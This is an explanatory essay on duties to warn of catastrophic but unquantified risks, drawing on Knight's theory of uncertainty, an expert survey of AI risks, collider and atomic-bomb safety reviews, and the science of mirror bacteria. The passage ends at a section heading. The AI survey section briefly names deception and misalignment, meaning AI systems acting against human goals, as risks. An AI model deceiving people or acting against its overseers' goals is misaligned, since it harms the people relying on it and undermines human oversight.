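# Duties to share risk information when catastrophic harm is possible but unquantified

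## What a duty to share risk information is, and what changes when no probability is known

A duty to share risk information is an obligation to tell other people about a danger they may face. Drug makers owe this duty to regulators and patients, employers to workers who handle toxic substances, and states to their neighbours after a nuclear accident. Some of these duties come from statutes or treaties, and others from court decisions on liability. Where no law applies, there may still be a moral duty. Usually, whoever has the information knows what the harm would look like and roughly how often it happens.

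The duty is harder to define when the possible harm is catastrophic, meaning mass death or a comparable loss, and nobody can say how likely it is. Physicists have faced this problem before new experiments, and biologists have faced it in work on dangerous organisms. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face it now. If people with risk information wait for a sound probability, the harm may happen first, but if they report every conceivable disaster, those who ought to listen will soon stop paying attention.

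### Risk, uncertainty and unquantified risk

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. He called cases without a known distribution "uncertainty". A fire insurer with records on ten thousand houses faces risk, while the first run of a new kind of machine involves uncertainty because there is no group of similar cases in which to count failures.

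Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct in a single decision, because people turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it. This fairly describes one person deciding alone, but a duty to inform involves at least two parties, and usually a court or regulator that checks whether the holder complied. An outsider cannot verify a hunch merely because its owner has expressed it as odds. Knight also allowed an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life, which nobody can treat as one bet among many, and catastrophes come close to that exception.

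An unquantified risk is a possible harm for which there is some evidence but no well-supported probability. The evidence might be a plausible mechanism, an unexplained test result or a near miss. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where the probability can't be measured and "risk" for cases where it can, but "risk" has its everyday meaning here. This definition adds the requirement of evidence to Knight's uncertainty because people would otherwise have a duty to report any disaster they could imagine.

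*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI presents a worse problem than the one Knight described, because analysts cannot list the harmful events and so have nothing definite to attach a probability to. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors already know what liver damage is and how harmful it is; they lack only its frequency among patients who take the drug. Since nobody can warn of an event that nobody has imagined, a duty to inform can cover at most what has happened and what somebody has thought of.

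Experts have estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. For each AI risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", started at one million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or an equivalent collapse of rights or institutions. Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems,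 such as deception or skill at designing weapons.

Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures are averages of opinion, not calibrated frequencies. The interval they give around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's mean and doesn't show how much individual experts differed. The experts disagreed sharply about how much weight to give catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values) and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rate. One panellist put the probability of catastrophe from governance failures at 40%, while the panel's average for that risk was at most 17%.

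Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these don't plainly contradict the panel's figures because they are for a different event. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The choice of experts also matters, since specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and some members of this panel had volunteered. Estimates of "the probability of an AI catastrophe" can still range from 0.01% to over 20%, depending on who makes them and what counts as a catastrophe. A risk can therefore be unquantified even when many people have estimated it, if no estimate has support that a sceptic would have to accept.

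If a law required developers to report any risk above 1%, a developer could often find a credible estimate below 1%. A duty's trigger, the event or level of evidence at which the duty begins, works better if an outsider can check it. Examples are a test result, an intrusion or a set of animal data.

### To inform, to cooperate, to take precautions

Suppose a company finds that a new process at its plant might release a toxic cloud over the town next door, through a reaction its chemists do not understand. A duty to inform would require the company only to tell the town what it has found. A duty to cooperate would also require it to consult the town, answer its questions and perhaps open the plant to a joint investigation. A duty to take precautions would require it to modify, limit or stop the process.

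The company can meet any one of these obligations and fail the others, though public argument often treats them as one. It might fit filters and tell no one, or publish a frank warning and carry on as before. A letter to the town council costs little, weeks of joint investigation cost more, and closing the plant may end the company's business, so it would be odd to demand equally strong evidence for all of them. Unlike a warning, which only passes on what the holder knows and doesn't know, cooperation can also change the probability everyone is working with, because questions and joint tests may reduce the holder's ignorance.

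Any duty to inform, in whatever field, has to settle six questions:

1. Who owes the information? The party that creates a danger, the party that discovers it and the state where it arises may all be different.
2. To whom do they owe it? A regulator, another government and the exposed public are the usual candidates.
3. On what evidence does the duty begin?
4. What must the holder tell, and by when?
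5. What may the holder withhold?
6. What follows a breach?

The lack of a probability most affects the evidence and the content of the message, but the holder still has information to report. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in which insurers estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb loaded with 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta on a day with a light south-westerly wind. Insurers can estimate their losses without any view on how likely the attack is. An AI developer or a laboratory could likewise report the mechanism it fears, the scale of the loss, its reasons for doubt and the work under way to learn more, without giving a probability.

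### The no-harm rule, due diligence and precaution

The basic obligation between states is the no-harm rule, under which a state must not allow activities on its territory to cause significant harm to other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known of the minefield and had warned nobody. The duty to warn was easy to state in this case because the mines were certain to be there.

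The rule usually requires due diligence, which means that a state must take the measures reasonably expected of it to prevent harm from its territory but does not have to guarantee the result. What counts as reasonable depends on the gravity of the danger and on what the state knew or should have known. Scientific doubt complicates this standard because a government can always plead that it had no proof.

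Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off protective measures. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, notes that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of the idea. A much-cited version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, if serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

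The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is weak. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it applies only to grave threats and lets states reject measures that cost too much. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a stronger version, which dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither version mentions a duty to inform anyone, and the Rio Declaration deals with notification and consultation separately, in Principle 19. Still, a warning is an inexpensive protective measure, and judges have had to consider how far precaution supports a neighbouring state's claim to information, notably in the dispute over the MOX plant at Sellafield.

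Sunstein accepts that regulators need not wait for certainty and that even a low risk may justify action. He objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks gives no guidance because every course carries some risk. A ban on a new drug spares patients its side effects but leaves others untreated, and closing a nuclear plant may lead a country to burn more coal. If each course needs proof of safety, the principle forbids the activity, a ban on it, and inaction. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and miss others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, fear what comes easily to mind, trust nature too much, and overlook both probabilities and the effects of regulation elsewhere in the system.

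Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that this misdescribes the principle as it is used. His version applies only to serious threats. It presumes regulation even when scientists do not understand the full extent of the danger, but lets the proponent rebut that presumption. The proponent need not show that there is no risk, and a legislature could accept proof that benefits outweigh costs. Sachs says drug approval in the United States already works this way. He also argues that putting the burden of proof on a product's maker gives it a reason to research possible harm before anyone suffers, which it would mostly lack if doubt counted in the product's favour.

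Philosophers have had a similar debate in medical ethics. Per Sandin argued that critics found a paradox in the principle only because they took it out of context. Holm answered in *Reply to Sandin* that paradox and paralysis remain even when the context is considered.

Sachs seems right about cases in which a legislature has already chosen which activity needs a licence, because that choice settles whose risks are weighed first. He concedes that strong precaution should not be a universal rule, and Sunstein's objection stands when the choice among several dangerous courses is still open. The objection has much less force against a duty to inform, because a warning forbids nothing. Its recipients can still weigh the danger of the drug against the danger of the disease, or decide that the danger is too remote to bother with. Informing people does create dangers of its own, but they are fewer,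 and one can usually identify them in advance.

### Why the holder should speak, and reasons for silence

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a claim against others who would expose them to danger, and that a favourable total of harms and benefits is not enough to override it. Exposure is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social practice of risk-taking that also benefits the exposed person, as road traffic arguably benefits people who walk beside it. People who do not know about a danger cannot judge whether the practice is fair or object to it. This reason for sharing risk information does not depend on knowing a probability. It also does not give each person a veto, since hardly any activity with worldwide consequences could go ahead if it needed everyone's consent. Telling everyone about the danger is a more modest requirement, and it can be met.

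The duty to share risk information also depends on the position of whoever holds it. Few people would excuse a driver who sees that a bridge has collapsed and warns nobody, even though the driver did not cause the collapse, because a warning would have taken so little effort and nobody else was there to give it. With AI, the people best placed to act are largely not the people most exposed. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. They assigned the main responsibility for dealing with those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

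Information also lets people protect themselves by storing supplies, moving away, tightening their computer security or pressing their government to act. This is the most practical ground for the duty but also the most conditional, because it applies only when recipients can do something useful with the information. When they can't, the duty has to rest on their claim to a say in decisions about the risk.

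There are also serious reasons for keeping quiet. False alarms cost money and make later warnings less credible. A useful description of a danger may reveal trade secrets about how a product works. A report may also become evidence against the person who files it. In American law, the privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals but not corporations, so a company cannot refuse to report on that ground, although its employees may. A duty that begins only when a firm knows of a danger also gives the firm some reason not to investigate. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by restricting the use of reports in court or by adding a duty to test.

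Spreading true information can also create dangers, called information hazards. Biologists who wanted to warn about mirror bacteria or bird flu had to ask whether someone could use the warning to cause harm.

Trade secrets and self-incrimination are mostly reasons to limit who is told and in how much detail, since a holder can often tell a regulator in confidence what it would not publish. False alarms and information hazards are stronger objections to sharing, because in a bad enough case either could make silence the right choice.

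### A worked example

In the example of the plant and the town, a disaster that strikes the town unprepared causes a loss of 10,000 units. The town can halve this loss by preparing, which costs 20. Preparing therefore saves an expected 5,000 times the probability of disaster, *p*, and is worthwhile when 5,000*p* exceeds 20, or *p* exceeds 0.4%. The company's scientists can only place *p* between 0.01% and 5%. Telling the town costs 1, which raises the threshold for a worthwhile warning to 0.42%. The example also assumes that the plant is worth 1,000 to society, all of which is lost if the company stops operating. The expected costs are then as follows.

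| Probability of disaster | Say nothing | Tell, and the town prepares | Stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 21.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.42% | 42 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 0.8% | 80 | 61 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 271 | 1,000 |

Closing the plant is not the cheapest option at any probability in the range. It would be cheaper than silence only if *p* were above 10%, and cheaper than a warning only if *p* were above about 19.6%, because a prepared town would lose less. The probability needed to justify closing the plant is more than forty times that needed to justify warning the town, so evidence can easily be strong enough for a warning but far too weak for closure.

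Whether the company should speak depends on how it weights the probabilities in the range. If it treats every order of magnitude between 0.01% and 5% as equally likely, the midpoint on that scale is about 0.22%, which is below the threshold. But expected loss depends on the average, which is about 0.8% because the high values pull it up, so telling saves 19. The evidence does not settle which weighting to use, and scientists convinced that the truth lies near the bottom of the range would reach the opposite result. Under any weighting, though, telling adds at most 20.5 to the expected loss, when *p* is 0.01% and the town prepares anyway, whereas silence can add as much as 229, when *p* is 5%.

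Cooperation strengthens the case for warning the town. Suppose *p* is either 0.01% or 5%, and a free investigation after the warning would show which. The town would prepare only if *p* is 5%, in which case preparation saves 230 before subtracting the cost of the warning. The warning is then worth its cost of 1 if the company thinks there is more than a 1 in 230 chance that *p* is 5%. Without the investigation, the town would prepare without knowing *p*, and that chance would have to be above 8% for the warning to be worth its cost.

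Other harms from telling can reverse the result, even if they are not enormous. With the average probability at 0.8%, an added harm above 19 is enough, and a disorderly evacuation or a collapse in house prices that destroys real value could cause that much. At 5%, the added harm would have to exceed 229. False alarms also count, and at 0.8%, about 124 of every 125 such warnings are not followed by a disaster. If a false alarm creates a one-in-ten chance that residents will ignore a later warning worth 229, the expected harm is 22.9. That is above 19, so the company should have kept quiet or found a more careful way to speak. An information hazard raises the probability of disaster itself. If news of the dangerous reaction helps a saboteur, the warning does net harm once it raises *p* by more than about 0.38 percentage points, nearly half its original value. That is far-fetched for most industrial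 hazards, but it may not be for instructions that help someone build a pathogen.

Trade secrets and legal exposure have to be counted differently. If disclosure hands a rival know-how worth 50, the rival gains much of what the company loses, so society loses only the research that firms give up because they expect to lose its benefits. The company itself, however, bears a cost of 51 and gets no benefit, because the savings from preparation go to the town. Left to itself, it will probably stay silent even where telling would leave everyone taken together better off by 19. A legislature that wants the town to be told therefore has to penalize silence, protect the secret, or do some of both.

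## Physicists who asked whether an experiment could destroy the world

During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and kept the question secret. Half a century later, physicists at two particle colliders faced similar questions and published their answers. Neither group had a well-supported estimate of the probability of disaster.

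### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how to build a fission bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which might heat the next layer of air, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think such a chain reaction could not happen, and the work continued.

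The fullest surviving calculation is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. LA-602 argues that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei supply the energy. Most of the loss occurs because electrons take up part of this energy and radiate it away, and air is too transparent to hold the radiation in.

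Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that nuclei react whenever they touch and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became worryingly small near 10 MeV, which is over a hundred billion degrees. But heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the bombs of 1945 held tens of kilograms at most. In a larger ball, escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the hot electrons.

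The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They did not claim to have proved it impossible, because the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Only people inside the Manhattan Project knew enough to judge the danger. On the eve of the first test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, so some people at the site heard about the risk, but nobody told the people of New Mexico. A public warning would have revealed the bomb, and nobody could have taken shelter from a burning atmosphere. Secrecy also hampered the science, because only people who already knew the secret could do further work on the question.

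### "Three in a million"

The only well-known probability for this danger comes from a magazine interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a number. LA-602 gives no probability and no result from which to derive one.

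In 2000, Kent asked Bethe, through an intermediary, about Compton's figure of three in a million. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that he did give the figure. It is therefore fair evidence of the risk Compton would have accepted, though poor evidence of the risk the bomb posed. The interview caused no controversy, even though a three-in-a-million risk to about 2.3 billion people meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

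### The colliders and their reviewers

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that the collider might create a black hole. In a published reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned another possibility, strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his remark brought a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

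Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist to review the dangers. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set out four conditions for a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, to consume the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, so that they attracted ordinary nuclei. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. One model of how particles clump together gave a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup> that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet.

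Concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, centred on black holes. Around 2001, theorists suggested that the LHC might make microscopic black holes if space had extra dimensions. A panel appointed by CERN accepted this possibility in 2003 but found no danger, because black holes should evaporate by emitting radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. No one had yet observed this radiation. In 2004, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called its existence an open question, although Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

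CERN then commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, from Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008). They considered what would happen if black holes were stable, rather than relying only on the argument that they would evaporate.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Both laboratories relied on the fact that nature already carries out similar collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues made the comparison in steps:

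1. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target matches an LHC collision if its energy is at least 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts.
2. About 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> such particles strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the planet's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> impacts.
3. The LHC's two main detectors would each see about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over their planned lifetime. Nature has therefore run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
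4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has been through about a billion such programmes. Both bodies still exist, so the collisions are presumably harmless.

The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at high speed, whereas two beams meeting head-on can leave a new particle almost at rest. A fast black hole without electric charge might pass through the Earth, while a slow one could stay and grow. Ellis and colleagues therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. If these black holes could grow quickly, they would already have destroyed such stars, but astronomers still see old ones. In theories where growth is slow, the Earth would survive for billions of years.

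Reviewers used the Moon's survival to bound the risk from strangelets at RHIC. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic-ray iron nuclei hit the iron in its surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> iron collisions at RHIC energies over the Moon's lifetime. They divided this by a million because most strangelets would break up before coming to rest, which left 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> effective trials. RHIC would make 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. Dividing that by the number of effective trials gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe.

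In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) used stars to limit the risk instead. Strangelets made in space would end up in new stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often this can happen. The published bounds depended heavily on the assumptions. The last column shows the expected deaths in a population of six billion if the true risk equaled the bound.

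| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 0.12 |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 1 | no limit |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 120 |
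| Supernovae, destruction over a billion years | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |

Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. The fourth row is closest to RHIC's actual conditions, and in that row the Moon's survival gives no assurance of safety. The supernova bounds fail if strangelets live long enough to start growing on Earth but decay in space before a star can form. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined ways the bounds could fail and stressed that these did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

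### What the published numbers conveyed

Kent objected mainly to how the physicists described their bounds. In their first version, the RHIC reviewers derived a bound of 1 in 10,000 under one set of assumptions and said it still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per decade adds up to 1 over that period, which is compatible with near-certain destruction at some point. When Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths, the leader of the CERN group called the calculation "absurd".

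Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. British policy on nuclear waste capped the annual risk to small groups at about one in a million. Kent argued that a consistent policy would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be far below 10<sup>-15</sup>.

These figures were upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. Jaffe and colleagues considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. Kent did not dispute that, but he pointed out that the laboratory had first offered the public a different argument. After his criticism, the reviewers removed their reassuring descriptions and said they were not judging what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider, and in April 2003 the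 laboratory's website still linked to the uncorrected text.

He later identified a subtler problem with the lunar bounds. They correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level, so its survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower.

The LHC reviewers avoided these difficulties by giving no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although at an Oxford conference Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, mentioned a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>.

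### If the safety argument is wrong

Such a tiny number assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separated the two questions with a standard formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The risk from the case where the argument is sound is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under 1 in a billion. The risk from the case where it is flawed is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. Replacing that figure with Mangano's 10<sup>-40</sup> would barely change the total, because almost all of the risk comes from the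 possibility of error.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals get. The supernova argument took about 30 steps, and an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Bomb physicists also made serious errors. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

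In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety review. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so people would find an intact Earth even if planet-destroying disasters were common. Earth's survival alone is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below 10<sup>-12</sup> per year.

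The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total of about one in a million, but they admit that nobody knows the value. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a mechanism for disaster. If the strangelet calculation were wrong, strangelets would still probably not exist. Without a firm value, the total in the example could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. The formula therefore can't supply the missing probability, but it shows that recipients also need to know how the argument could fail and what protection would remain if it did.

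A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The total risk in the example then falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. The 2008 safety case for the LHC had three layers: black holes should evaporate, stable ones should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth or Sun, and dense stars rule out dangerous neutral ones. These layers share some physics, so multiplying their failure rates would exaggerate the protection.

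### The challenges in court

In 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They argued that the US Department of Energy had helped pay for the collider without properly assessing its environmental effects. The court dismissed the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so the law on environmental assessment did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing to sue. CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries, France and Switzerland.

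The German Federal Constitutional Court also refused in 2010 to hear a complaint from a citizen who wanted her government to act against the experiments. It held that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the damage she alleged, however large, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. This is a modest requirement for a trigger, since a complainant must describe a mechanism but need not estimate its probability.

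In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Johnson (2009) explains that judges struggle with such claims because they cannot follow the physics and every potential expert has a stake, either a career in the field or a fear of dying. The usual test for an injunction also fails. A judge normally weighs the harm to each side and the claim's likelihood of success, but if the harm is the loss of everything, almost any probability above zero favours stopping the experiment. Applied consistently, that reasoning would let anyone halt any project by claiming it could destroy the world.

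Johnson suggests that judges examine matters they can assess without settling the physics. They could ask whether the theory behind a safety case is liable to be defective and whether its authors might have been careless. They could also look for credulity, neglect and bias. Many of these questions concern the institution's conduct, which courts have long experience judging. A court would still need jurisdiction, and the American lawsuit failed for lack of it.

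### Publication and self-review

Publication let outsiders find mistakes. Kent corrected the interpretation of the RHIC bounds, Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument from survival, and doubts about Hawking radiation led CERN to make a stronger safety case. LA-602 recommended more work but received no outside scrutiny while it was secret. But publication gave the public almost no influence over whether the colliders would run. The RHIC review appeared as Brookhaven was preparing to start the machine. CERN's second review came out in June 2008, less than three months before the first beam circulated in a collider that had cost billions.

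The reviewers were also close to the projects. Johnson notes that CERN presented its 2003 panel as independent although one of its six members worked there. He counts all five of the 2008 reviewers as members of CERN's theory division, though the published review lists a Moscow address for one of them. Their case against stable black holes relied heavily on a paper that Mangano, one of the five, had written with Steven Giddings, an American physicist who later held a visiting post at CERN. At RHIC, Marburger had asked the committee to gather "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario, which is a narrower task than looking for danger.

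None of this shows that the reviewers were wrong. They understood the physics better than their critics, and CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so disinterested experts were scarce. Even Kent had financial support from CERN. But bias makes an undetected flaw more likely, and in the formula the chance of such a flaw can matter more than the calculated risk. In 2000, the physicist Francesco Calogero wrote that most colleagues he had discussed RHIC with seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity.

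Reviewers employed by a project can fulfil part of the duty to inform by describing the feared mechanism, the evidence and the weak points of their argument, and often nobody else can do this as well. But they should not decide how much risk is acceptable for people who never agreed to bear it, or certify that their own argument is sound. Kent wanted governments to agree in advance on acceptable bounds on risk and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues proposed that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" made an objective assessment, with each criticising the other. Both processes have to begin before a laboratory has spent the money and announced the starting date.

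### The six questions

| Question | Atomic bomb | Colliders |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The project's leaders, morally; no law required a warning | The laboratories and the governments that fund them, mainly as a moral duty |
| To whom? | In practice, only cleared colleagues and superiors | Funding governments and the public |
| On what evidence? | A plausible mechanism that theorists could not at once exclude | A plausible mechanism, in practice with pressure from the public |
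| What, and by when? | The calculation and its gaps, before the first test | The mechanism, the bounds and their assumptions, while the design can still change |
| What may the holder withhold? | Weapon details; secrecy covered the danger too | Almost nothing, since the physics was already public |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Loss of trust; the lawsuits produced no ruling on the physics |

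## Mirror bacteria and bird flu: when the warning itself may be dangerous

Biologists who warn of a dangerous organism have to ask whether a reader might use the warning to build it. Physicists didn't have this problem when they published their safety reviews of the colliders, because nobody could use the reviews to make a black hole. In 2011, an American advisory board tried to limit what two teams could publish about making bird flu spread more easily, but it changed its mind a few months later. In 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

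### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, so somebody would have to build it. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Building a mirror bacterium would require making its mirror molecules and assembling them into a living cell.

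*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes how a mirror bacterium might cause a catastrophe. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in soil, water and the bodies of animals. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. But it recognises them largely through receptors shaped to fit molecules of one handedness, so a mirror bacterium might multiply undetected until it killed its host. Other animals and plants depend on similar receptors. Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check could not attack it. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans.

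Experiments support parts of this account. Before the body can make most kinds of antibody, it has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces, and mirror proteins resist cutting. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, while mice given the normal versions did. They also cite people born without one of two molecules that relay the immune system's first signals of infection, about 40% of whom die before adulthood, even with antibiotics and vaccines.

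These patients are an imperfect comparison, because the bacteria that kill them evolved to live among natural molecules. In the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert roundtable, participants observed that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at causing disease. They did not know which effect would be larger. How well mirror bacteria could feed themselves is also one of the main unknowns. Assuming that nutrients never run short, McCarty and Moorhouse calculate that a single mirror cell whose numbers grew by 10% a day would have more than 10<sup>31</sup> descendants in two years, more than all the bacteria now on Earth.

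Each step therefore has some evidence behind it, but nobody has observed the whole sequence or anything close to it. Settling the matter would require making a mirror bacterium and seeing what it does, which is what the warning is meant to prevent. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of Adamala's co-authors on the paper, said in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

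Experts also disagree on the timing. James Smith, another author, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that most synthetic biologists in the field expect mirror bacteria to be possible in 10 to 30 years, though the geneticist George Church thinks it could take only a couple. Participants at the British roundtable reached some consensus on "at least decades". Smith put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion.

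### How enthusiasts came to issue a warning

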